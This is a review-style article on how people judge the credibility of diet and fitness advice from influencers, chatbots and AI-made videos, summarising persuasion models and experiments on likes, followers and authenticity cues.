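# Popularity, authenticity and fluency as reasons to trust AI-generated diet and fitness advice

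## How people judge health advice they cannot check

Credibility heuristics are mental shortcuts people use to judge advice by a surface sign, such as a doctor's title, a tidy layout or a few thousand approving readers, instead of checking its content. Research on these shortcuts grew out of the study of persuasion and later spread to websites and social media. They matter for advice on food and exercise because most people who receive it cannot test it. Few can read a nutrition trial, and people cannot feel their cholesterol rise. Artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies some of this advice, through chatbots that write answers and programs that generate voices, faces and video. This raises the question of which shortcuts people still use when software has written the advice, and whether they believe more of it than its accuracy warrants.

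### One question in three forms

Suppose a woman learns from a blood test that she has high cholesterol and wonders whether she can keep eating eggs. On Instagram, a fitness influencer with a large following has posted a photo of his omelette and written that two eggs a day did his cholesterol no harm. She types the question into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and gets several orderly paragraphs. Later, a video platform shows her an AI-generated video in which a presenter in a white coat answers the same question in forty seconds.

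The three answers could give identical advice. What differs is the cues, the visible signs that set off a heuristic. An endorsement cue is a displayed sign of other people's approval, such as likes, followers, shares or ratings. An authenticity cue is a sign that the poster (the identifiable person or account that publishes the advice) is sincere and speaks from experience. A source label is a statement of who or what produced the advice. In typical cases the cues fall out like this:

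| Cue | Influencer's post | Chatbot answer | AI-made video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | A named person with a history of posts | None, only a product name | An account, perhaps with no presenter behind it |
| Endorsement cues | Likes, followers, comments | None | Likes, views, shares |
| Credentials | Sometimes a line in the profile | None of its own, though it may mention medical bodies | A white coat or a title in the script |
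| Authenticity cues | His own story, his own kitchen | None | A generated face that can recite a personal story |
| Fluency and order | Uneven | High | Usually high |
| Replies to the reader | Occasional, in the comments | Immediate and fitted to her question | Rare |
| Sign of machine origin | None | Obvious | Only where someone has added a source label |

A chatbot's answer lacks most of the social cues that social media researchers have studied, but an AI-generated video can display nearly all of them, including signs of personal experience that nobody had.

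### Credibility and the two routes to persuasion

In psychology and communication research, credibility means how believable a reader finds a message or its source, whether or not it is accurate. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, trace it mainly to the reader's beliefs that the source knows the subject (expertise) and will report honestly what it knows (trustworthiness). Because these beliefs vary between readers, two people can disagree about whether the same answer is credible.

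People can judge a source's expertise and trustworthiness differently. An influencer may have no medical training, but his followers may be sure that he means what he writes. A viewer may take a presenter in a white coat for an expert and still suspect her of selling supplements. People also treat someone who has lived through something as an authority on it, which Metzger and Flanagin call experiential credibility. This credibility is often well earned, but a man who describes how eating omelettes affected his cholesterol knows only his own result, if he had it measured, and not what will happen to a reader's cholesterol.

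The elaboration likelihood model is the best-known account of when people weigh the content of a message and when they rely on the look of its source. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set it out in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. "Elaboration" is their term for how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message. On the central route, the reader compares the arguments with what she already knows, and her attitude follows from the thoughts she has as she does so. On the peripheral route, a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source, shifts her attitude without her weighing the arguments. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and most reading falls somewhere between them.

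A reader's place on the continuum depends on motivation and ability. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes. But people don't have time to scrutinise every message, so they save the effort for matters that affect them. Ability depends on what readers already know, whether they are distracted and whether they can understand the message. When either motivation or ability falls, readers rely more on cues.

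Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested how motivation affects what persuades people. They played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recording that argued for a compulsory comprehensive exam in the final year. Half the students were told that the university might adopt such changes the following year, and half that any change was ten years away. The recording gave either strong arguments, with statistics and data, or weak ones that relied on quotations and personal examples. Students were told it was based on a report by either a local high-school class or a national commission led by a Princeton professor. When the exam was ten years away, students agreed significantly more if the report was attributed to the commission. When the exam might affect them personally, the source made no significant difference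 and the quality of the arguments had a stronger effect.

In the same experiment, the students also rated how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale. The prestigious source raised that rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Listeners inferred expertise more from the message than from the credential, so a source with no credentials, such as a chatbot, can still seem like an expert if it writes like one.

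Our reader has good reason to take the central route on the egg question, since her own arteries are at stake, but she may not know enough to do so. The Missouri students could judge an argument about exams because they were familiar with exams, whereas she may have no idea how much cholesterol in food affects cholesterol in blood, or what kind of study could settle it. Petty and Cacioppo recognized that a highly motivated person who cannot evaluate a message may have to rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. Much health advice puts people in this position.

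People can also read less carefully than they think. Chaiken (1980) found that participants with little stake in an issue were persuaded by a speaker they liked, while those with a high stake ignored likability and were persuaded more by six arguments than by fewer. Petty and colleagues objected that listeners can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them. Similarly, someone who reads a chatbot answer with nine bullet points may believe she has studied the case for eggs when she has mostly noticed how many points it contains.

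In the model, a source's expertise can work as a shortcut, but it can also serve as an argument or prompt the reader to look more closely. Attitudes that rest on cues also tend to fade sooner and predict behaviour less well than attitudes that rest on arguments. An experimenter who asks people how credible a post was a minute after they read it may therefore overestimate how much the post will change what they eat.

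### From interface feature to judgment

Petty and Cacioppo developed their model for speeches, advertisements and broadcasts. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, asked what the technology itself adds, and proposed a chain that runs from a feature of the interface to a belief about the content:

1. The interface has an affordance, meaning a capability that suggests something the user can do. Sundar groups these under modality (text, sound, pictures, video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. The initials give the model its name.
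2. The affordance produces a cue, such as a visitor counter, a chat window or a list of top results.
3. The cue triggers a heuristic, a rule that the user already has in memory.
4. The heuristic yields an estimate of the content's quality (how relevant, complete or objective it is), and from that estimate the user arrives at a judgment of credibility.

Sundar's own example is an interactive shopping site that offers visitors a chat with a customer-service agent. The offer makes a visitor think of good service, and the visitor concludes that a company with good service probably supplies good information. The chatbot's answer about eggs fits the same pattern. The program lets her write back (the affordance), and its second reply takes up the medication she mentioned in her first message (the cue). Sundar's contingency heuristic covers exchanges in which each message builds on the earlier ones.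 Here it would lead her to see the answer as relevant to her and therefore believable, whether or not the sentence about eggs is true.

Sundar adds that a heuristic operates only if the reader notices the cue, the rule comes readily to mind, and the rule suits the task. A white coat meets all three conditions when the subject is cholesterol, but it would have less effect in a film review. He also distinguishes using a heuristic from lazy thinking. A reader can apply "experts can be trusted" deliberately, as one step in longer reasoning, though more often she applies it without noticing.

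Each of the three forms of the egg advice can trigger heuristics described in the model. The influencer's like count can trigger the bandwagon heuristic ("if many people approve of this, it is probably right"), and the generated presenter's coat can trigger the authority heuristic. Video can trigger the realism heuristic, by which people trust what they can see over what they only read about. The chatbot can trigger the machine heuristic ("a machine produced this, so it is objective and precise") or, if its manner is human enough, give people a sense of dealing with a social being.

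It is harder to predict which of these rules will have the most influence. The realism rule predicts that people will favour video over text, but Sundar cites several studies in which college-age participants rated informational content more highly as text than in audiovisual form. He suggests that people still associate print with strict editing. A flashy new format may also seem cool to one user, who then believes the content more, and superficial to another, who believes it less. Because the model has so many rules, some of which conflict, it can accommodate almost any result after the fact. It is most useful as a list of what to look for on a screen, and only experiments can establish how much each item matters.

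People often mention surface features when they comment on a website's credibility. Sundar describes an early survey of more than 2,500 people about the credibility of websites, in which nearly half of the open-ended comments mentioned the look of the design and almost 30 percent mentioned how the site arranged its information. He notes that even highly motivated users of health sites appraise the surface first.

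### The shortcuts people report, and the ones they may not notice

Where Sundar reasoned from the features of technology, Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, asked people directly. They ran focus groups with 109 participants and drew six heuristics from the discussions:

- Reputation: people prefer a source whose name they recognise. A famous chatbot benefits from this as much as a famous clinic does.
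- Endorsement: people believe what others believe, whether those others are friends or a crowd of strangers.
- Consistency: people accept a claim once a second, independent source agrees with it, and then stop looking.
- Self-confirmation: people find information credible when it matches what they already think. The egg lover needs little evidence for eggs.
- Expectancy violation: people reject a site that disappoints them in some way, for instance with spelling mistakes or intrusive questions.
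- Persuasive intent: people distrust information that seems to be selling something.

Three of these heuristics work differently on a chatbot answer. The answer contains few spelling mistakes, so readers rarely reject it for bad spelling as they would a careless website. If it carries no advertising, readers see no sign of a sales motive, as they do in the influencer's discount code for egg-white powder. The consistency heuristic becomes less safe because it depends on the second source being independent, and a reader may confirm the chatbot's answer on the same web page the chatbot took it from.

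Focus groups can establish which reasons people give, but they are much weaker evidence of what persuaded them. Sundar observes that people who accept a message automatically can seldom explain why, and will only report that it seemed credible. Participants may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. In a survey of 3,991 American adults that Metzger and Flanagin summarise, double-checking facts was among the most common strategies people named, alongside trusting their gut. But in other studies they review, internet users reported verifying information only "rarely" to "occasionally", and mostly by whichever method took the least effort.

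Meinert and Krämer (2022), in *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, timed people's decisions to try to avoid relying on self-report. They reasoned that a cue that works as a shortcut should save effort and make decisions faster. Each of their 185 participants made 48 choices between two imaginary sources of information on Facebook. The sources were described only by plus or minus signs for expertise, other users' ratings, a picture and length, with no message to read. People took about 4.7 seconds to choose when the two sources differed in expertise, but about 7.1 seconds when expertise was the same, and in that case they felt less certain afterwards.

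That result fits the idea of a shortcut, but the second part of the prediction failed. Someone who relies on a single cue should ignore everything else, yet the number and direction of the other cues still changed how long participants took to choose. A choice is also easier when the options differ on the attribute people care about most, even if they are still considering the rest. The rows of plus signs in the experiment are also very different from the diet advice people see in everyday life. The experiment supports the view that expertise strongly influences judgment and speeds it up, but not the stronger view that people see a credential and consider nothing else.

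Most of the remaining evidence comes from experiments in which researchers vary one cue, keep the message the same and compare credibility ratings. *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content* (Jenkins, Ilicic and colleagues, 2020), a review for nutrition communicators, found 25 such studies. Most participants were students. Researchers most often varied cues such as the number of likes and the source of the post. None of the studies measured authenticity, although marketing researchers consider it central to celebrities' influence.

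### When a shortcut is reasonable

Shortcuts are reasonable when the cue tends to accompany accurate advice and checking that advice takes a lot of time or effort. People have limited time and attention, and Metzger and Flanagin point to growing evidence that simple rules can lead to decisions as good as those that laborious analysis produces.

Whether to accept advice unchecked depends on three quantities: the chance q that advice with a certain cue is wrong, the harm L from acting on wrong advice, and the burden c of a check that would catch the error. Accepting the advice unchecked makes sense as long as qL is smaller than c. A cue is useful if it identifies advice with a low q. A cue that is as common in wrong advice as in right advice doesn't help the reader estimate q, however reassuring it looks. For the woman with high cholesterol, c might be the burden of a doctor's appointment,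 and L depends on how much of her diet she is about to change.

Signalling theory, which Metzger and Flanagin apply to online sources, offers one explanation for why some cues go with accuracy. The most reliable signals are those that are hard to fake or hard to obtain. For example, a medical degree takes years, and an average over thousands of ratings is difficult for any one person to manipulate. Clear, well-organised prose used to be such a signal to some extent, because a writer had to spend effort on it and usually had to understand the subject. A chatbot can produce such prose with almost no effort whether its claim is right or wrong, so good writing is now a weaker sign of knowledge. Readers who learned to rely on it when authors were human may go on doing so.

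Popularity is evidence of accuracy only under certain conditions. *Use of credibility heuristics in a social question-answering service*, a study of a site where users answer one another's questions, invokes the Condorcet principle, which holds that a group's pooled judgment may be more accurate than any individual's if the group is large, independent and diverse. Its members also need some knowledge of the subject. Diners who recommend a restaurant have eaten there, but most people who like a post about eggs and cholesterol have no such knowledge to pool, and many saw the earlier likes before adding their own, so their judgments are not independent.

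Expertise is a better guide, though it is harder to rely on in nutrition. Jenkins and colleagues cite the researcher Marion Nestle, who identified 76 industry-funded nutrition studies between March and October 2015 and found that 70 reported results favourable to the sponsor. Readers who hear about such findings may discount real expertise along with the fake.

### Over-trust, discrimination and calibrated trust

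Credibility is a perception, so measuring it cannot show whether the perception was justified. That requires comparing the perception with the accuracy of the advice, and three terms are useful for doing so. Over-trust means accepting advice more often, or with more confidence, than its accuracy warrants. Discrimination is the difference between how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. Calibrated trust means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

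Let A be the share of correct advice that people accept, B the share of incorrect advice that they accept, and p the share of all the advice that is correct. Discrimination is then A − B, and perfectly calibrated trust would mean A = 1 and B = 0. Out of every 100 pieces of advice, 100p are correct, and people accept 100Ap of these. The other 100(1 − p) are wrong, and people accept 100B(1 − p) of those. Dividing the wrong advice they accept by all the advice they accept gives

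share of accepted advice that is wrong = B(1 − p) / (Ap + B(1 − p)).

Some invented values show how the formula behaves:

| Correct advice (p) | Accept if correct (A) | Accept if wrong (B) | Discrimination (A − B) | Share of accepted advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 8% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 25% |
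| 95% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 5% |

When A equals B, the formula reduces to 1 − p. Readers who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice therefore end up with the same share of errors in their beliefs as there is in the source. Making these readers warier of all advice does not lower that share. In the second row, their acceptance rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, but one in five of their beliefs is still wrong, and they also miss a good deal of correct advice. In the bottom two rows, undiscerning readers of a very accurate source end up with a smaller share of wrong beliefs than fairly discerning readers of a poor one.

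The first two rows also show that over-trust and poor discrimination are different problems. When 80 percent of the advice is correct, readers who accept 90 percent of it accept too much and readers who accept 60 percent accept too little, but both groups are equally unable to tell good advice from bad. Even readers who accept 80 percent, matching the accuracy of the source, could be accepting advice at random.

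A high trust rating is therefore not evidence of over-trust on its own. Suppose people rate a chatbot's diet advice six out of seven for trustworthiness, on average. That may be sensible if the advice is right 95 times in 100, but not if it is right half the time. The rating contains no information about p, and no rule converts a six into a probability that the advice is correct. A general opinion of a source also doesn't show how people respond to a particular wrong answer, which they might trust less or just as much. To find that out, researchers have to show people both correct and incorrect advice and record which of it they accept, because a study that uses only correct answers can measure A but not B.

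## Likes, followers and shares as signs of credibility

Suppose the influencer's omelette photo shows 12,000 likes. For that number to make the woman with high cholesterol more willing to believe him about eggs, she has to notice it, take it to mean that many people agree with him, and treat their agreement as evidence. The bandwagon heuristic covers only the last step. It doesn't apply to readers who don't notice the likes or don't take them as agreement, which may be one reason why experiments on likes, followers and shares give such mixed results.

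### From a number to a belief

Many researchers measure only the count of likes, followers or shares and the credibility rating. Xiao and Myers (2025), in *Following the Herd*, point out that this design cannot show which rule readers applied, if any. In two experiments with a mock online shop, they therefore also measured "bandwagon perception", a shopper's sense that other people think well of a product. Higher review scores raised this perception, which helped to explain why shoppers were more willing to buy high-scoring products.

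A review score averages the verdicts of people who could have given one star, whereas a like count leaves out people who dislike a post, who usually just scroll past. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers infer agreement from likes. They showed people false headlines with high, low or no counts of likes, retweets and comments. The counts made no difference to 628 participants' estimates of how widely other people believed the headlines. In another experiment, with 7,788 participants, average reliability ratings were 2.68 with high counts, 2.76 with low counts and 3.07 with no counts.

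In a further experiment, Traberg and colleagues replaced the counts with the percentage of earlier participants who had believed each headline. When that percentage was high, estimates of wider agreement rose from 49 to 61, and reliability ratings rose from 2.34 to 2.83. Comments that treated the headline as true had a less certain effect, which was significant only after the researchers excluded participants who had failed an attention check. People were influenced by what others believed when they knew it, but they couldn't learn it from a like count.

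*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) also reports an experiment in which engagement counts did not significantly affect a news headline's credibility, but ChatGPT's verdict on its accuracy did. One explanation the paper offers is that counts look arbitrary outside a familiar platform. Another possibility is that only the verdict was about accuracy.

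A reader who takes a count as approval can draw two conclusions from it. She may believe a claim about eggs and cholesterol because many people approve of it, or she may choose a breakfast because many people eat it, without forming any view on cholesterol. Researchers on social norms make a related distinction between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what people approve of. Others' behaviour can serve as evidence that something is sensible, while their approval adds a social reason to conform. Marketers use the distinction too. *Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of a field experiment on advertisements, recommends displaying high like counts when a brand wants to look widely accepted, and treats winning likes and winning clicks as separate goals.

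*Effects of Social Endorsement Cues* (Rheu, 2021) examines both kinds of norm in two experiments on health misinformation. The invented Instagram posts promoted senna tea for "detox" or apricot seeds as protection against cervical cancer. Each post named a health advocate without giving qualifications, promised quick results and included a testimonial. In a pilot study, young women rated the apricot-seed message 4.8 out of 7 for credibility on average, so the claim was fairly believable to begin with.

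Rheu then varied whether a post had many or few likes from strangers, and whether people close to the participant had liked it. Likes from close contacts had more influence on what participants thought others did and approved of. They also increased participants' intention to share the post and to try the remedy. Credibility was higher among participants who thought people close to them approved of the remedy, and among those who thought users in general were taking it.

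This suggests that friends and strangers influence readers differently, but the direction of causation is less certain. Rheu measured norms and credibility in the same participants, 107 in one analysis and 197 in another. Someone who already finds a remedy plausible may assume that her friends would approve of it, which would produce the same correlation. A Facebook experiment by Phua and Ahn, summarised in a review by Jenkins and colleagues, also supports the importance of friends. Friends' likes mattered more for trust in a brand than the total number of likes did, and the total had no direct effect once the researchers controlled for how intensively participants used Facebook.

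### The average effect is small

*Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?* (Wang, Chu and Huang, 2023) is a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 161 effect sizes from 41 studies. On average, visible signs of approval or crowd behaviour raised credibility, but only slightly. The effect was larger when the message concerned marketing, when the source was not an expert, and when participants came from collectivistic rather than individualistic cultures.

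Two of those conditions, a non-expert source and a marketing message, are common in fitness content. When an influencer without credentials recommends a protein powder, his like count should therefore matter more than the same count under a hospital's post about fibre. The effect did not depend on features of the cue, such as whether people left it on purpose, as with a like, or as a by-product of using the site, as with a view. Readers who treat a view as equivalent to a like are making a mistake, because people also watch videos they disagree with.

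*How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) reports that, across 18 studies with 14,188 participants, source cues and social cues together raised perceived credibility by 0.307 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a random person who saw a cue would rate the post as more credible than a random person who did not about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Authoritative sources had stronger effects, so the figure for endorsement alone would be lower. Students also responded more strongly than other participants, and much of the earlier research relied on students.

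An average effect that small makes null results likely in single experiments. A researcher needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Many experiments on likes are smaller than that, so their null results often can't rule out a modest effect.

### Experiments with health posts

Borah and Xiao (2018), in *The Importance of 'Likes'*, ran one of the few experiments that involved exercise. They showed students Facebook posts about physical activity or alcohol, with either 2 or 150 likes. Some posts described the benefits of a healthy choice and others the risks of an unhealthy one. The source was either an expert body, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or an unknown author. The number of likes had no significant overall effect on the source's credibility in either of the two studies (p = 0.93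 and p = 0.09), but students rated expert sources as more credible than unknown authors in both.

Likes did matter in combination with other features. Borah and Xiao found that the most credible message was a post about benefits, from an expert source, with many likes. *Message framing and credibility assessment* (2015), a master's thesis at Washington State University with 340 participants, used the same design for posts about physical activity and also reported a three-way interaction. The topic and design overlap so closely that the thesis may not be an independent replication. The result also fits poorly with the meta-analysis, in which approval helped non-experts more than experts. An interaction among three features is easy to find by chance and hard to explain afterwards, so the absence of an overall effect of likes deserves more weight.

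*Credibility in Online Health Communities* describes an experiment in which 373 people visited a mock health forum as newcomers. The researchers varied whether posts had likes and whether moderators had medical credentials. Credentials made the source seem more trustworthy and more expert, while likes affected neither perception. An experiment of this size, with participants split evenly, would fail to detect a 0.2 standard deviation increase in credibility about half the time, but would probably detect an increase of 0.3. The result therefore makes a large effect of likes unlikely in such forums, but it is compatible with the small average effect that Wang and colleagues found.

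Other experiments do find that signs of approval raise credibility. *Assessing credibility factors of short-form social media posts* tested invented health posts on three crowdsourcing platforms, where people do short online tasks for pay. More likes and shares raised credibility on two of the platforms but not on the third. Rheu also cites a study by Jucks and Thon in which a good star rating from anonymous users raised the credibility of a medical statement as much as an expert's approval did. Ratings may raise credibility more than likes because raters can also give a low score.

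A larger following does not always earn more trust. Westerman and colleagues found that a Twitter account with 7,000 followers earned more trust than one with 70 or 70,000. Accounts that followed about as many people as followed them also seemed more competent than accounts with a wide gap between the two numbers. Yet Jin and Phua found that a celebrity gained credibility from a following of more than 14 million. The point at which a following seems too large therefore depends on how famous the person is, and for a fitness influencer it lies somewhere between the levels for an unknown person and a film star.

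Lin and Spence obtained similar results with retweets, the shares of a Twitter post. In a 2018 experiment, trust was highest when a post had 400 retweets, somewhat lower at 40 and lowest at 4,000. Ratings of competence fell steadily as retweets rose from 40 to 4,000. Their earlier experiment suggests that the effect depends on who is posting. Participants rated a peer's page least competent when its posts had no retweets, but gave the CDC's page its highest ratings for competence, goodwill and trustworthiness in that condition. Approval from others may give a peer credibility that an official body already has, which fits the stronger effect for non-experts in the meta-analysis.

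Jenkins and colleagues explain the drop at high numbers as a reverse bandwagon or "snob" effect, in which people who want to think independently trust popular content less. That is plausible, but a very high count can also suggest that a post is contentious. *NudgeCred* (2021) added credibility cues to news on Twitter. In its interviews, one user said she usually read retweet and reply numbers as a sign of popularity, while another took the project's own crowd cue, based on questions in the replies, as a sign of controversy. Someone who sees 4,000 shares on a warning about food may suspect a scare. The retweet experiments cannot separate this suspicion from a dislike of following the crowd.

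*More "likes" or no "likes"?*, an experiment with tweets that corrected false claims, measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high on it found the source most credible when the tweets carried no popularity data. They seem to have held a like count against the source, although the elaboration likelihood model suggests that careful readers would ignore it.

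### How much ten endorsements are worth

Whether readers should respond to popularity is a separate question from whether they do, and a simple calculation helps to answer it. Suppose that people who come across diet advice approve of it with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. These are invented figures for a crowd that knows a little about the subject. One approval then multiplies the odds that the advice is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten people judge the advice independently and all approve, the odds change by

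(0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58.

A reader who had thought the advice equally likely to be good or bad would now be right to put the chance that it is good at 98 percent. Ten slightly informed people can together provide strong evidence, but only if each judged the advice independently.

Now suppose that only the first person judges the advice and the other nine copy her regardless of what the advice is. Their approvals add no evidence, so the factor is back to 1.5. If all ten approve because the poster has visible abdominal muscles, and would have approved of bad advice from him just as often, the factor is 1 and the reader has learned nothing about the advice.

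| How the ten approvals arose | Odds multiplied by | Chance the advice is good, if it was 50% before | Chance the advice is good, if it was 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgments | 58 | 98% | 94% |
| Three independent judgments, seven copies | 3.4 | 77% | 46% |
| One judgment, nine copies | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Approval of the poster's looks | 1 | 50% | 20% |

All four rows would appear on screen as a post with ten likes. The reader needs to know how many separate judgments produced that number, but platforms don't show this.

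Like counts also don't usually show how many people considered the advice and declined to approve it. The factor of 58 assumes that all ten people who judged the advice liked it. If another ten judged it and withheld their approval, each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6 under the same assumptions, and the ten refusals exactly cancel the ten approvals. A high like count can therefore reflect the size of the audience more than its approval.

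Approval can even be evidence against advice. If people prefer exciting promises to dull recommendations, they might approve of bad advice with probability 0.6 and good advice with probability 0.4. Ten independent approvals would then divide the odds that the advice is good by about 58. This could happen with diet advice, where "eat more vegetables" competes with a tea advertised to flatten the stomach within days.

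Xiao and Myers cite evidence of copying from a study by Fu and Sim, who found that the number of views a YouTube video already had predicted how many it would gain later. *The Bandwagon Effect* (2022), a theoretical paper on how websites learn from their users' reactions, concludes that when people follow one another, even a great deal of feedback may not accurately show what they like. Copying can therefore make popularity counts misleading even on matters of taste, where users know their own preferences.

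### Popularity and quality in fitness content

Marocolo, Meireles and colleagues (2021), in *Is Social Media Spreading Misinformation on Exercise and Health in Brazil?*, assessed 15 recent posts from each of 33 Instagram accounts on exercise and health, all with more than 100,000 followers. Accounts with more followers tended to have less qualified owners, with a moderate correlation of −0.45. The researchers rated qualifications on a scale from none to a doctorate, and about three quarters of the owners had an academic or professional qualification, so a less qualified owner was not necessarily untrained.

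For the reader, the quality of the posts matters more than the owner's degree. Marocolo and colleagues gave each of 33 accounts a score out of 20, with up to 15 points for sound and practicable recommendations and the rest for the owner's qualifications and the use of references. Accounts averaged 39 percent of the possible points. The correlation between followers and quality was −0.178, which was not statistically significant. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.49 to 0.18. A strong tendency for bigger accounts in this group to give better advice is therefore unlikely, but the data are consistent with a weak positive link, no link or a moderate negative one.

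The sample also included only accounts that were already popular, so the study compared large followings with very large ones. A person with 200,000 followers might still give better advice, on average, than a person with 200. But the study does weaken the case for choosing between two well-known influencers by follower count.

Credentials were not a dependable guide either. More qualified account owners did not score significantly better, even though qualifications counted towards the score. Every owner posted at least once outside their own field, as when a nutritionist prescribes exercise. Of the 495 posts, 95 cited a scientific reference, but the reference supported the post's claim in only 13. The posts averaged 8,430 likes, while the accounts averaged about 1.1 million followers, so likes came from fewer than one follower in a hundred. The like count does not distinguish followers who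 never saw a post from those who saw it and were unimpressed.

Curtis, Prichard and colleagues (2023), in *Hashtag fitspiration*, audited 100 leading accounts in "fitspiration", the genre of images and slogans meant to inspire people to exercise. They selected 60 accounts that appeared on more than one web page listing top accounts, then added the 40 with the most followers from the remaining names. Only 41 of the 100 passed the audit. Curtis and colleagues call an account "credible" if it is free of potentially harmful or unhealthy content, and they did not check whether its exercise advice was correct. The most common reason for failing, which applied to 41 accounts, was having fewer than four fitness posts among the latest 15. Sexualised or objectifying images ruled out 26 accounts, nudity or inappropriate clothing 22 and extreme body types 15. Some accounts failed for several reasons.

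The audit shows that popularity is a weak sign of quality, since many of the best-known accounts either contained little exercise or displayed bodies in ways that researchers have linked to dissatisfaction and low mood. It did not include less popular accounts for comparison, so it cannot show that fame makes content worse. Of the 39 owners whose accounts passed, 21 had a relevant qualification and 19 promoted a commercial brand. Most of those 19 mentioned the brand only in their posts, so a newcomer who looked at the profile and the follower count would miss the sales motive.

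Large followings are still commercially valuable. In a meta-analysis of 39 experiments on influencer advertising, Hayes, Golan and their co-authors found that influencers with the largest followings were more persuasive than celebrities, while those with the smallest were less persuasive. Someone selling a supplement therefore has good reason to build or fake a following.

### When readers suspect the numbers

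People can buy likes and followers or generate them with automated accounts. Warranting theory holds that the harder it is for a person to alter a cue about themselves, the more weight readers give it. On this view, a friend's comment on someone's profile is better evidence than the profile itself. Readers who learn that like counts are easy to fake should stop relying on them and judge the post by other means.

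Lee, Liang and colleagues tested that prediction with 2,304 Americans in *The Impact of Social Endorsement Cues and Manipulability Concerns* (2021). Half first read an article about the manipulation of likes and shares, and the other half read one about sport. Everyone then saw a Facebook news post with high, low or no endorsement cues. For example, some posts had 3,800 likes and 3,200 shares in the high condition, and 8 likes and 2 shares in the low condition. The posts were about either support for a third political party or marijuana use among teenagers.

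The size of the counts made no significant difference. Posts that displayed any endorsement counts scored slightly lower for credibility than posts without them (3.41 against 3.54 on a six-point scale), a barely significant difference. Reading about manipulation had a larger effect, lowering ratings from 3.59 to 3.28. Ratings fell whether or not the post displayed counts, so distrust of the counts cannot fully explain the drop. Lee and colleagues think the warning made people suspect that the news or its source could be fake.

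Political news may be a special case. Lee and colleagues note that most of the studies in which endorsement raised credibility concerned health or shopping, where readers have fewer loyalties to defend. Even so, a campaign that teaches people about fake followers could make them doubt accurate posts about cholesterol as well as inaccurate ones. The experiment did not compare accurate news with inaccurate news, so it cannot show whether the warned readers became better at telling them apart.

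## Personal stories, appearance and sincerity as signs of credibility

Readers who distrust like counts can still judge the poster. An influencer who recommends eggs might film himself in his kitchen, talk about his own blood test and have visibly lean arms. A follower may take these as better evidence than likes, which anyone can buy.

Researchers call this quality authenticity. The 2020 review by Jenkins and colleagues defines it as being true to oneself, so that what a person thinks, feels and does reflects who they are. Authenticity is distinct from credibility, but the two overlap in practice. *Non-green influencers promoting sustainable consumption* (2023) treats trustworthiness as part of both, so a questionnaire on authenticity and credibility may measure trustworthiness twice.

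### What users mean by "real"

Users tend to call a poster "real" when they tell a personal story, have visible results on their own body, look unpolished and don't seem to be selling anything. In *Young Adults' Use of Different Social Media Platforms for Health Information*, Lim, Molenaar and colleagues (2022) analysed four weeks of online discussions from 2017 among 165 Australians aged 18 to 24. Many participants thought they could tell by instinct whether a health video was accurate. They went by the presenter's looks, personality and "realness", and when a presenter said something had worked for them, participants took that as evidence that it worked.

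Appearance was a more ambiguous sign of credibility. Some of the women in these discussions equated a good body with health, and one trusted a model's information because looking her best was the model's job. Another woman scrolled past such accounts because she suspected surgery and saw them pushing products. She preferred a trainer who did not look "plastic". A good body seems to persuade only viewers who believe that the advice produced it.

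For *#Healthpromotion*, Shine, Minehan and Knight-Agarwal (2022) interviewed ten women aged 18 to 35, who found authentic people the most credible. They meant people who showed their acne and cellulite and talked about bad experiences as well as good ones. Discount codes and affiliate links lowered their trust. One woman said she had often seen someone mention a health problem on Monday, hint at a remedy on Wednesday and offer a discount code for it two days later. Six of the ten worked or studied in nutrition or marketing, so they may notice selling more readily than most people.

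Teenagers in another Australian study judged websites and social media differently. Raeside, Jia and colleagues (2022) held five focus groups with 32 people aged 13 to 18 for *Navigating the Online World of Lifestyle Health Information*. On websites, participants looked for references and checked claims against other sources. On social media, they looked for a named person with stated credentials, a blue verification tick and a large following. Most also found attractive, well-produced content more credible, which seems to contradict the women's distrust of polished content.

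The two groups may have meant different kinds of polish. The women objected to filters and rehearsed performances, which hide something about the person, while the teenagers were talking about layout and production. The young adults in the study by Lim and colleagues trusted professional-looking videos with a real person in them more than videos with a robotic voice and stock images.

Participants in a more recent study described more checking. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, Parks, Albury and colleagues (2026) ran focus groups with 53 people aged 18 to 25 in Jamaica and the United Kingdom. Participants said they compared sources, read the comments and considered how open the poster was before they trusted a food video, though they may have overstated how careful they were.

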